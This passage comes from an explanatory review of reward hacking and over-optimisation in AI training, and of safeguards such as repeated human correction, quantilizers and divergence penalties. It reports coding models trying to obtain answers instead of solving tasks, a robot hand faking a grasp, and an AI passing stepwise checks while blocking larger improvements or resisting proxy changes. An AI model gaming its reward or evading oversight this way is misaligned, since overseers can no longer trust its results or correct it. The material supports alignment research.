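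In the simulations, the rule prevented a fall in true reward every time, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was known to be close to the true reward. If the assumed limit on the angle is too small, the result can be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the limit from the amount of training data or from expert judgement, which is feasible for a small task. For human values, as Cross's team pointed out, nobody can guarantee a limit on how wrong the value model is.

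### Whether decline is inevitable

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) is a long survey of research on *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward without doing the intended task. Reward hacking is broader than over-optimisation because it can happen from the start of training and can leave true quality unchanged. The survey attributes it to evaluators compressing many human standards into one score. A sound answer and a convincing bad one may then score the same, and optimisation favours whichever is easier to produce.

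Length is the most familiar example. People often prefer longer answers, reward models learn the preference, and language models then pad their answers. The survey cites evidence that length accounts for much of the apparent improvement from standard training. Reward models that check reasoning step by step also give longer steps higher scores, even when the logic is the same.

Reward models that reasoned in words before giving a score scored answers in fixed test sets more accurately than models that gave a score immediately. But when researchers used the reward models to train other models, which makes those models' answers less like the test examples, the advantage shrank and often reversed.

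The experiments are too mixed to support Wang and colleagues' claim that an eventual fall in quality is "a structural guarantee" when a system optimises a compressed objective. True reward did not fall with network size in four of Pan and colleagues' nine cases, and about four fifths of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments showed no fall. In one version of the Atari game, the proxy rewarded a pilot for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so the true score rose as well.

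*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) summarises work by Khalaf and others on best-of-n and similar methods. According to that work, true quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

These counts provide only limited reassurance, because the proportion of harmful cases depends on which proxies the experimenters invented, and an experiment that shows no fall may have stopped too early to find one.

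### A legal model that stopped answering

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward depended on how many cases the model cited, how much legal jargon it used and how long its answer was, but not on whether the answer was correct. During training, this proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while true reward stayed near zero.

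| On 320 test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Gave a usable answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct when it answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |

Nearly all of the lost accuracy came from questions the model no longer answered. It may have kept its modest legal ability, but the 65.7% is based on only about 35 answers. On a smaller test set, the model answered five questions and got one right.

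The true reward barely reflected this collapse, which shows that even a measure of actual correctness can miss a failure its designers did not expect. The reward was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Before training, 50% of answers were right and 40% wrong, which averages +0.10. Afterwards, 7.2% were right and 3.7% wrong, which averages +0.035. The average had hardly changed, although the model had become almost useless to anyone with a question.

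The model may have learned not to answer. Sahoo and Shenk prove that never answering is an optimal strategy when the reward does not penalise it and answering brings no advantage in style or length. But many answers may instead have been cut off, because Sahoo and Shenk limited every response to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), the required answer came at the end, and the reward encouraged the model to write more than would fit. Running the trained model with a higher limit would help to distinguish between the two explanations, but they have not yet done so.

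The experiment shows that this kind of failure can happen, but it does not estimate how often, since nobody would seriously train a legal assistant on jargon alone. Its advantage is that accuracy was measured against labelled answers, so the collapse in accuracy cannot be a mistake by a model acting as judge.

### Prompts, robots and coding agents

Over-optimisation can happen without any change to a network, when someone rewrites a system's instructions and keeps whichever version scores best. Wahi describes a working system that identifies defects and explains them to an automated judge. One revision of its instructions used vocabulary that the judge scored highly, which raised the share of explanations that passed from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

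A single true score can also rise while something important gets worse. *CriticHack* (2026) reports this in simulated robots trained on rewards from a model that evaluates visual input. The robots succeeded at their tasks more often, but one specific kind of failure also grew. The simulator measured both independently of the reward. A chart of overall success would have shown only improvement.

Leading models now do much of their work in programming, where developers usually reward them for passing automated tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested leading models on 20 hard programming tasks and found that nearly all of them tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out. Gui thinks they learned this in training environments where the answer was accidentally available. The study counts attempts, so it shows that models try to exploit the proxy but doesn't measure how much true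 quality suffers as optimisation increases.

Better measurements are becoming possible. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants opportunities to cheat in 89 realistic coding tasks, so that software can detect when an agent takes one. This avoids the need for another model to judge whether an agent cheated, but it can detect only the kinds of cheating that someone thought to plant. The release includes 2,225 records of agents at work.

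### From these tasks to a society

The same qualitative pattern has appeared in different kinds of system and with different substitutes for ground truth, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one method. An AI optimising a value model for a whole society could plausibly overshoot in the same way, and Pan and colleagues' results suggest that an upgrade could cause this suddenly.

These numbers cannot be applied to changes in a society. A figure such as 5.9 nats measures the difference between two probability distributions over short texts. Nobody knows how to write down the corresponding distribution over the ways a society might develop, or what α and β would be for human values. The safe distances differed even between two methods of optimising the same language model.

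Using models as judges probably makes some of the results too optimistic. A gold model and its proxies learn from similar text and may make the same mistakes, which would not create a gap between their scores. Gao and colleagues add that human judges can also choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. They also expected that their formulas might fail for systems that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which their models could not do.

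An experimenter can see when the true score peaks because it is measured alongside the proxy, and can go back to an earlier version of the system after passing the peak. A government would have only other proxies, such as incomes, surveys and complaints, and could not return the country to an earlier state. The changes could also alter the standards of the people judging them, whereas a gold model stays fixed.

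People can, however, notice problems that scores don't measure. Many of the failures in these experiments were obvious to anyone who looked, such as when the legal model gave no answers. Passengers stuck on a slip road would complain within the hour, even as the average speed improved. Human observation helps less with the delayed harms that Neth describes.

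## Changing the world in steps and correcting the model between them

An AI that changes the world in small steps can gather evidence about conditions nobody had data on, and people can correct its value model while its mistakes are still small. For example, the family's free-time program has ratings only from weeks with up to 2 planned hours, but its straight-line model predicts that 30 hours would be best. Suppose the family lets the program add only 2 hours at a time and rates each new week before it adds more.

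At 4 hours the program predicts a value of 3.6 and the family reports 3.2. The ratings keep rising, to 4.2 at 6 hours, 4.8 at 8 and 5 at 10, then drop to 4.8 at 12, so the family goes back to 10. The week at 12 hours was worth 0.2 less than a week at 10, whereas a week at 30 would have been worth 20 less. Nobody needed to know the formula for true value. But the size of the steps matters. With 10-hour steps, the program would go from 2 hours to 12, the family would report a large improvement, and the next step would take them to 22 hours, which is worth −2.2.

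This family gives accurate ratings, notices problems within a week and can undo a step. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the outcome depends heavily on conditions like these when there are many attributes to trade off.

### Checking the AI at fixed intervals

To their model of attributes and limited resources, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a person who can intervene at regular intervals. At each check:

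1. The person sees the present state of the world and everything that has happened so far.
2. The person keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the AI off.
3. The AI optimises the current proxy until the next check, or leaves the world alone if it is off.

Each proxy is still incomplete because the person can include only a limited number of attributes, but they can choose different ones each time. They can also stop the AI before it does harm, so the remaining question is how much good it can do before they stop it.

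If the person knows only that the AI will raise its proxy, the best result they can guarantee is no change at all, which they get by switching the AI off immediately (Proposition 3). The AI might destroy much of an attribute that the proxy omits for a negligible gain in one that it includes. For instance, the recommendation system could wipe out content diversity to raise ad revenue by a hundredth of a point, cutting true value from 17 to about 11. More frequent checks would not help, since the model at this stage puts no limit on how fast the AI can do damage.

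Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the AI is *efficient*, meaning that it changes the world only as much as it must to achieve its gains on the proxy. An efficient system may still reduce diversity, but only to free resources for the attributes in its proxy. This is a strong assumption, because an AI has no reason to avoid waste that its proxy doesn't measure. If two routes are equally quick and one runs through a flower bed, a delivery robot that minimizes only travel time could take either.

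### Finding a proxy that works nearby

The person now has to decide which attributes to name. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the amount by which true value rises for each extra unit of resources spent on it:

sensitivity = (true value gained per unit of the attribute) / (resources used per unit of the attribute)

In the recommendation example, each extra unit of an attribute adds 1 to true value. Resource use is the sum of the squares of the attribute levels, so an extra unit of an attribute at level s uses about 2s more resources, and its sensitivity is 1/(2s). The scarcest attributes are therefore the most sensitive. At the starting point, ad revenue and engagement quality are both at 2, so each has a sensitivity of 0.25. Diversity is at 6 and has a sensitivity of 0.083, and well-being is at 7 and has a sensitivity of 0.071.

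In Theorem 3, a person names the most sensitive attributes and uses a proxy that measures true value with all the other attributes held at their present levels. Within some region around the present state, every efficient change that raises the proxy then also raises true value. The AI may still take resources from omitted attributes, but it puts them where they do more good. For example, moving a small unit of resources from diversity to ad revenue loses 0.083 in value and gains 0.25.

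The theorem holds only within a region because sensitivities change as the AI moves resources. The benefit of a small change is proportional to its size, while the error from treating sensitivities as constant grows with the square of its size. The benefit therefore exceeds the error only if the change is small enough.

At the start, the two scarcest attributes are ad revenue and engagement quality, the two attributes in the designers' original proxy. So the corrected system begins the same way as the uncorrected one, which ended at a true value of 14.1.

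### The recommendation system with corrections

The table illustrates one possible run in which the person always names two of the scarcest attributes. The AI begins by taking resources from diversity.

| Step | Attributes in the proxy | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 2 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 17 |
| 1 | Ad revenue, engagement | 2.74 | 2.74 | 6 | 7 | 18.48 |
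| 2 | Ad revenue, engagement | 3.61 | 3.61 | 5 | 7 | 19.21 |
| 3 | Ad revenue, engagement | 4.18 | 4.18 | 4 | 7 | 19.37 |
| 4 | Engagement, diversity | 4.18 | 4.82 | 4.82 | 6 | 19.83 |
| 5 | Ad revenue, engagement | 5.09 | 5.09 | 4.82 | 5 | 20.00 |

After step 3, diversity is the scarcest attribute. With the old proxy, the AI would have kept reducing it. The person names diversity instead, and after two more steps the platform's value is within 0.005 of the best possible.

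Proposition 4 limits how far the AI may go between checks. If its speed is at most ε and the person checks at intervals of δ, it can travel at most εδ in each interval. As long as that distance keeps it inside the region from Theorem 3, each interval is certain to leave people better off.

In this example, the AI must move at least 6.7 units from the starting state, measured in a straight line through the four attributes, before an efficient gain on the proxy can leave the platform no better off. After step 1 the distance is 4.6, and after step 2 it is 2.0. An AI that moves one unit a week could safely run for six weeks at the start, but for less than two weeks after step 2. As the balance improves, fewer worthwhile trades remain and the AI can overshoot sooner. A schedule of checks that was safe at first can therefore become unsafe even if the AI never speeds up.

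Suppose instead that nobody checks until the system has reached (7, 7, 1, 1). The proxy has risen from 4 to 14, but the platform is worth 16, less than at the start. The person correctly names diversity and well-being as the attributes that are now scarcest. If the next check comes just as late, the AI can reach (1, 1, 7, 7), also worth 16, so the platform ends up worse than it started even though the person chose the right attributes each time. The AI may pass through the ideal state, (5, 5, 5, 5), both times, but nobody checks at that point.

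### Reaching the best possible state

Steps 4 and 5 in the table went better than Theorem 3 guarantees. After step 3, ad revenue, engagement and diversity were almost equally scarce, and the person could name only two of them. The AI happened to take resources from well-being, which was plentiful. If it had taken them from ad revenue, true value would have stayed at about 19.37, the most the platform can be worth while well-being is at 7. In general, guaranteed improvement ends when the most sensitive attributes are tied and there is one more of them than the proxy can include.

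Proposition 5 removes this obstacle by combining corrections with an AI that keeps every omitted attribute exactly where it is. The person names the most sensitive attribute together with the least sensitive one, and the AI moves resources between them. Starting again from (2, 2, 6, 7):

| Attributes in the proxy | New level of each | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Ad revenue, well-being | 5.48 | 18.95 |
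| Engagement, diversity | 4.47 | 19.90 |
| Ad revenue, engagement | 5 | 19.95 |
| Diversity, well-being | 5 | 20 |

Four proxies are enough to reach the best state. The AI can fully optimise each one because nothing outside the proxy changes, so every gain on the proxy is a real gain.

In the proof, true value never falls from one correction to the next, so it must approach some limit. If two attributes still had different sensitivities at that limit, naming them would raise true value further. All the sensitivities must therefore be equal, and when returns diminish, a state with equal sensitivities and no spare resources is the best one available.

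Such an AI would be hard to build because it would have to hold steady many attributes that nobody has described to it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard. Proposition 5 requires both this ability and a person who makes the right corrections.

### What the guarantee assumes about people

Even with an efficient AI, the guarantee in Proposition 4 depends on four abilities:

- **Seeing the whole state.** The person has to know the level of every attribute, including those that have never been in a proxy. On the platform, that includes community well-being, which the designers can barely measure.
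- **Judging it correctly.** If the person had named diversity and well-being at the start, true value would have risen by about 0.6 while there were spare resources, then fallen with every trade.
- **Responding in time.** The AI must still be inside the region when the correction arrives.
- **Keeping control of the objective.** The AI must not prevent people from changing its proxy or switching it off.

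Neth's objection that people can't measure everything applies to the first two. But the theorem requires slightly less than complete measurement, since the person in the recommendation example only needs to rank the attributes by scarcity. Families and governments make similar comparisons when they ask where the next pound or hour would do the most good. These comparisons can be useful without exact numbers, though people often get them wrong and can't rank an attribute that nobody has thought of.

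Delayed feedback may be a greater problem than measurement. Suppose the platform has 4.6 units of room, as it does after step 1, and damage to well-being takes two years to become visible. Even if people check every day, the AI could move for two years before they see the effect of what it did, so it would have to move slower than 2.3 units a year to stay within that room. If the damage appeared only after 20 years, as some effects on children might, the limit would be 0.23 units a year. The AI's speed limit therefore depends on the slowest important feedback.

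The members of a society would also rank the attributes differently, and the time they took to agree would add to the delay. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a single person and leave conflicting preferences, uncertainty about preferences and the limits of human rationality to future work. In their model, the AI never influences the person's judgement, and later steps can reverse any earlier one. Later sections cover cases where an AI distorts the feedback or does something that nobody can undo.

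### Repeated feedback in language models

Language model developers already work in steps on a small scale. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes a cycle in which they repeat reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in rounds, each time collecting comparisons of the updated model's answers. The new comparisons cover the kinds of answers the model now gives, so the observed range of answers moves with the model.

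*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether this repetition prevents over-optimisation or only delays it. As in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a large "gold" model stood in for people. It had 7 billion parameters, the language model had 410 million, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the gold model chose between the latest language model's answers to each of 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a new reward model and optimised the language model to score well on it.

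Each round narrowed the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the language model had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point, while in the fourth it stayed positive even at large distances. But the gains shrank from round to round, and for most methods they began to level off after the third. A little over-optimisation remained after the fourth round with every method the researchers tried.

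The reward models trained on comparisons from all the rounds performed best. Some of that advantage must come from having more data, since by the fourth round they had four times as much. However, reward models trained only on the newest comparisons also did much better than those from the first round, with no more data. Evidence about the AI's current behaviour is therefore more useful than the same amount of evidence about its original behaviour.

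The results also depended heavily on which version of the language model the researchers started each round with. The model did best when they discarded the optimised version each time and trained the original again with the improved reward model. When they continued from the previous round's version, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting each round partway between the original and optimised versions produced steady improvement but could not fix the worst runs.

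This is discouraging for gradual value learning in a society, because the most reliable method in the experiment depended on starting again, and a society would have to carry on from wherever the last step left it. But the rounds were long, at 6,000 optimisation steps each, and the failed runs had already gone too far before the first correction, which is what Proposition 4 warns against. The experiment doesn't show how well carrying on would have worked with shorter rounds.

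There is also no general proof that repeated correction converges. A reward model is *performatively stable* if optimising a language model for it, having raters judge the results, and retraining the reward model on those judgements produces the same reward model. A theorem guarantees steady progress towards such a model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the AI's behaviour. Wolf and colleagues point out that this condition generally fails in reinforcement learning, where a slight change in the reward can lead to very different behaviour.

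### More frequent corrections

Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind varied the interval between corrections in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). They trained a 9-billion-parameter language model on choices made by a much larger simulated rater. One version collected all its feedback before training began, another updated after every 25,600 choices, and a third updated after every 64. Periodic updates worked better than collecting all the feedback in advance, and shorter intervals worked better than longer ones.

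The most successful version also selected which pairs of answers the rater compared. It wrote sixteen answers to each question, used 100 slightly different reward estimates to predict which the rater would prefer, and submitted the pair for which the predictions differed most. When asked whether a remark was positive or negative, for example, it learned little from comparing "Positive" with "Positive sentiment" and much more from comparing "positive" with "Neutral". With fewer than 20,000 choices, it performed as well as the version that used 200,000 choices collected in advance. The researchers project a thousandfold gain in efficiency at a million choices, but they extended the fitted curves well beyond the data to get that figure.

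With frequent updating, earlier methods of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number to every training signal. They found this fix by trial and error, so frequent correction may not be stable in a different kind of system.

Choosing informative questions also conflicts with caution. *General Exploratory Bonus* notes that most systems learn only from what their own randomness produces, which is inefficient, so some researchers reward them for trying uncertain options. An odd answer wastes a few seconds of a rater's time, but the most informative change to a society might be the one whose effects are hardest to predict, and people would have to live with the result.

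Some of the benefit of repeated correction doesn't require asking people anything new. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann and Ishida (2025) retrained the reward model during optimisation on the original comparisons, giving more weight to those that resembled the language model's current answers. This produced significantly better results than standard training. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) goes further and has the reward model improve itself at each step using the language model's latest answers. Such methods make better use of what people have already said, but they can't reveal opinions that people have never expressed, so people would still have to be asked about new kinds of situations.

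Repeated rounds of training have also improved performance in longer conversations. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) trained language models to negotiate by repeatedly deploying them and learning from the results. In two of the tasks, the share of negotiations that ended in agreement rose above 95% after the first round of training. Later rounds added less, and performance could level off or fall slightly, so the paper recommends keeping the best version so far instead of the latest. The reward in these tasks came from the outcome of the negotiation, so the results show that learning in rounds can work but are weaker evidence that it can repair a faulty value model.

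Wolf and colleagues and Asghari and colleagues both used simulated raters that respond immediately and, like the gold model in earlier experiments, never change their standards, so results with people might be worse.

### Whether continual correction can prevent a catastrophe

Marklund and colleagues proved that a safe objective may need an impractical amount of information, but their proof applies only if designers fix the objective in advance. Updating the objective continually should reduce the amount needed at the start, because people can react to what they see the AI doing, and the AI can ask them about outcomes it is unsure of and learn about their wishes from its surroundings. But the researchers don't determine when continual updating can prevent a catastrophe.

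This could greatly reduce the information designers need, as in the example with a million groups of outcomes, where they needed far less if they knew which group was attainable. But people would have to give their opinion after the AI had worked out what it could do and before it acted, because even accurate feedback would be useless after a catastrophic outcome.

A later paper by the same researchers gives a better definition of catastrophe without settling the question. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, measure an AI against two reference points. *Baseline value*, B, is how well things would go if nobody deployed the AI. *Orthogonal value*, O, is the value of a world whose arrangement has nothing to do with what people want, such as a Minecraft landscape of random blocks where players had been building a city. An AI's performance V is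 catastrophic to degree η if it loses at least that share of the difference:

V ≤ B − η(B − O)

A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the baseline, but only by a tiny share of the difference between baseline value and orthogonal value. In the paper's numerical example, people gradually move a simple grid world towards a state they like. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the present state and 3.7 from improvements that people would make later. Orthogonal value is zero, so an AI that froze the world as it is would lose 47% of the difference.

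That result exposes a weakness in checking an AI step by step. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell compare each state with the one before, and in their model people can change the world only through the AI. In reality people also improve things themselves, so an AI could pass every check by making life slightly better each year while preventing larger improvements that people would have made on their own. To notice this, people would need some idea of how things would have gone without the AI, perhaps from places where it had not yet been introduced.

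*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) studies a learner that can consult a supervisor, and looks for conditions that guarantee it will avoid irreparable harm. According to the paper, nearly all theories of machine learning assume that no single mistake does too much harm. Most algorithms that learn as they go try essentially every possible behaviour to see what works, which is reasonable only if every mistake can be repaired. The paper's learner would be corrected before it took an unfamiliar step, whereas the person in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work waits to see the result.

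## Limiting how strongly an AI optimises while its model is incomplete

Corrections protect people only if they arrive before the AI has changed society too much. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume a limit on the AI's speed, but a designer would have to build one. Some proposals limit how far an AI's choices may depart from those of a trusted person or system, while others make the AI cautious about anything it can't predict well.

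### Choosing at random from the best tenth

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a design called a *quantilizer*. It needs a trusted distribution, such as the probability that a sensible person would take each possible action. It then works as follows:

1. Rank the actions by the AI's own score.
2. Keep the top-scoring actions that together make up a share q of the trusted probability.
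3. Choose one of these at random, in proportion to its trusted probability.

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that planned the family's dinners would choose at random from the best-scoring tenth of the dinners they might have cooked anyway. At q = 1, it would only imitate the family. As q shrinks, it approaches an optimiser that considers only dinners the family might cook.

Step 3 can multiply an action's probability by at most 1/q. If no action has negative harm, multiplying each action's probability by its harm and adding up gives:

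expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the trusted person

If the person would cause a disaster once in a million choices, a 0.1-quantilizer will cause one at most once in 100,000, even if its value model ranks disasters highest. This limit holds even if nobody knows which actions are disastrous. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises Taylor's work, quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way.

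The method works well with the value model that had a thin spike at the worst state. That spike covered 0.03% of states, so a 0.1-quantilizer starting from random states would land in it at most 0.3% of the time. Otherwise it would reach a state worth about 0.95 on average, whereas an AI that took the highest-scoring of a million states usually ended up in the spike.

The bound weakens when an AI makes many decisions. A 0.1-quantilizer that makes six separate choices can make a particular sequence of actions up to a million times as likely, so something a person would do once in a million attempts could become certain. Applying the method once to a whole six-step plan keeps the factor at ten but gives the AI less room to improve. The bound also helps little if the trusted person's ordinary actions already have high expected harm.

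*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also depends on whether the score is too high or too low. It holds if the score can overestimate true value by any amount but underestimate it only by a limited amount. Suppose the family's Sunday visits to a grandmother always involve a bad dinner. The program scores those dinners low, so they drop out of the top tenth, and the family loses visits that mattered far more than the food. If the score can be wrong by any amount in either direction, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

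Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and an ordinary optimiser leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than the optimiser on all three tasks but beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, where q = 0.01 worked best. Only one task, a pinball game, met the conditions for the guarantee, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on it. This may be partly because the networks only approximated true quantilizers.

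### Penalising distance from trusted behaviour

AI companies use a softer limit. When they train a language model to score highly on a reward model, they subtract a penalty for moving away from the original language model:

objective = average score − β × KL divergence

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the exact solution to RL with a KL penalty of weight β. The solution is the Boltzmann optimiser with optimising power k = 1/β, so a heavier penalty means weaker optimisation.

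*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example with three possible outputs. The original model gives a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time, and 2% of the time an answer that exploits a flaw in the reward model. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Applying the Boltzmann formula at different strengths gives:

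| Optimising power k | Good answer | Mediocre answer | Exploit | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| 10 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.82 |
| 30 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.86 |
| 100 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.78 |
| 200 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.55 |
| Unlimited | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |

Optimisation improves on the original model until k reaches about 120. A 0.5-quantilizer would do slightly better than any KL penalty here, with an average of 0.88, because it would choose the exploit only 4% of the time. But a 0.02-quantilizer would always choose the exploit, so q also has to be set correctly.

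For a very small k, true value changes by k times the covariance between score and true value under the original behaviour. This explains the early improvement, because if the two are positively correlated there, some small amount of optimisation must increase true value.

Marklund and colleagues prove a related result that they call *Goldilocks' Law*. However few bits of information designers can supply, they can choose an objective within that limit and a suitable strength of optimisation that together do better than the best an AI can do while knowing nothing about its environment or what people want. This requires only that the AI's equally promising default actions can differ in true value, since otherwise it gains nothing by preferring one to another.

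The theorem is encouraging but weaker than its name suggests. It proves that a suitable objective exists, but not that every poor objective would work, and it gives no way to find the right strength of optimisation. In the table, k = 30 is close to ideal and k = 200 is worse than leaving the model alone, but only someone who could measure true quality could tell.

### When a KL penalty fails

KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even if an AI makes a very rare choice far more common. Suppose a reward model overrates one output in every t² by t points or more. One output in a trillion would then be overrated by at least a million points. An AI that produced such an output once in every 100,000 outputs would raise its average score by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence below 0.0002 nats. Nobody would benefit from the higher score, because it would come from the reward model's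 flaws and the rest of the AI's behaviour would be unchanged.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, an AI can reach any average score while staying as close as it likes to the original model and being no more useful. If errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true value, the penalty for moving away from the original model works, and relaxing it raises true value indefinitely where true value has no upper limit. A quantilizer's cap on how much more likely any output can become holds in both cases. At q = 0.1 the cap is tenfold, so a one-in-a-trillion output can't become more common than one in 100 billion.

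Kwa and colleagues then examined two real reward models, whose scores mostly looked light-tailed. The best text they found by deliberate search was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only 0.026. This is reassuring for those two models, but the researchers think future sources of reward may have heavier tails. The reassuring theorem also assumes that errors are unrelated to true value, which they think is probably false in practice.

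Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that developers who penalise an agent for departing from a trusted policy are wrong to compare only actions. In one of their simulations, an agent gives insulin to a diabetic patient and optimises a proxy that puts too much weight on the cost of the drug. If the agent gives slightly less insulin at each step, its actions stay close to the trusted treatment, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare the situations the agent reaches as well as its actions.

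They also replace KL divergence with *chi-squared divergence*. Both are averages over the new behaviour, but KL averages the logarithm of how many times likelier each outcome has become, while chi-squared averages that multiple minus one. An outcome that has become a million times likelier counts as about 14 in KL and about a million in chi-squared. *renyi divergence as a secondary objective* describes a family of such penalties, with KL at one end, the quantilizer's cap on the largest multiple at the other, and chi-squared in between.

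With this distance, Laidlaw and colleagues can guarantee a minimum for the true gain:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence))

Gains are in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the trusted behaviour. Suppose r is 0.8 and scores follow a bell curve. A 0.2-quantilizer raises the proxy by 1.4 and has a chi-squared divergence of 4, so by the formula true reward must rise by at least 0.25. A 0.01-quantilizer raises the proxy by 2.7, but its divergence is 99, so the formula rules out only losses larger than about 4.

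Three of their tasks came from Pan and colleagues' simulations. The table gives true reward. Higher is better, and figures are comparable only within the same row.

| Task | Trusted behaviour | Proxy with no limit | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
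| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Any of these penalties was much better than none. But the figures are for the penalty strength that produced the highest true reward among those the researchers tried, and designers who could measure true reward wouldn't need a proxy. The theorem has the same problem, because calculating the right strength requires knowing r.

### When the trusted behaviour is itself a learned model

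For a language model, the trusted reference is usually a network trained to imitate people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this weakens the limit in situations unlike anything in the network's training data, which is where the limit matters. A well-designed imitator is uncertain what people would do in those situations, so it gives some probability to actions that no person would take. An optimiser can pick those actions and still count as close to the imitator.

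Suppose an imitator gives a probability of one in 2^100 to the rule "act normally until something unprecedented happens, then do whatever maximises reward". An agent following this rule would diverge from the imitator by only 100 bits of KL divergence, or 69 nats, over its whole lifetime. The language models in Wolf and colleagues' experiments diverged by 200 nats or more. The argument relies on the rule being short, because an imitator that gives simpler explanations higher probability can't give a very low probability to a simple rule that its data have never contradicted.

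Cohen and colleagues prove that more data hardly helps, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring and the limit a designer could safely allow grows more slowly than any computable function that keeps growing. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions after enormous amounts of driving. Their proof concerns an ideal imitator that nobody could build. They also trained an agent with a KL penalty towards Mixtral, an open language model. The agent exploited the model's uncertainty about simple behaviour, with results they describe as bad but not catastrophic.

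### Penalising side effects

Designers could also penalise an AI for changing things that nobody asked it to change. A household robot sent to fetch a book might lose a point for every other thing it alters. But it would then lose one point for moving a cushion, one for burning the only photograph album, and trillions for the air molecules it moves by walking across the room. To weight changes by importance, designers would need the knowledge of human values that the AI lacks. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly argue that fixed constraints on an AI's behaviour only move the difficulty from writing the objective to writing the constraints.

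Alexander Turner and others have tried to avoid this by measuring what the AI could still achieve after an action. Designers give the robot a set of arbitrary extra goals, and it loses points whenever an action makes it much better or much worse at reaching them than doing nothing would. Moving the cushion barely affects the score, but burning the album loses points because it permanently rules out any goal that involves the photographs. Taking over the family's bank account would also lose points, because it makes many goals easier. The penalty discourages destruction and the pursuit of power, and designers don't need to list what people value to use it. However, it measures the robot's abilities, not the family's, and can miss any harm that doesn't affect the chosen goals.

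Designers also have to choose a baseline for measuring change. If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, the robot has a reason to stop the family from changing things themselves. If the baseline is what would have happened without the AI, a medical AI that saves a patient has caused a large change, and could reduce its penalty by letting the patient die later.

Exempting intended effects from the penalty helps less than it seems to, because those effects have further consequences. A cure for a common fatal disease would alter pensions, housing and family life for decades. A penalty strict enough to prevent those changes would rule out the cure, but loosening it to allow the cure would also allow equally large changes that nobody wants.

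### Assuming the worst about unfamiliar options

An AI that averages over its uncertainty can still choose an extreme plan, as the family's free-time program did when it planned 30 hours. A pessimistic program would score each plan by the lowest prediction among the three formulas that fitted its data. It would choose 10 hours, where that score is highest, at 5.

This is the true optimum because the most pessimistic formula happens to be correct. If the most optimistic one were correct, 10 hours would be worth 13, and the family would miss out on a week worth 69. Other formulas that fit the data give values that collapse just past 2 hours. A program that also accounted for those formulas would never leave the observed range.

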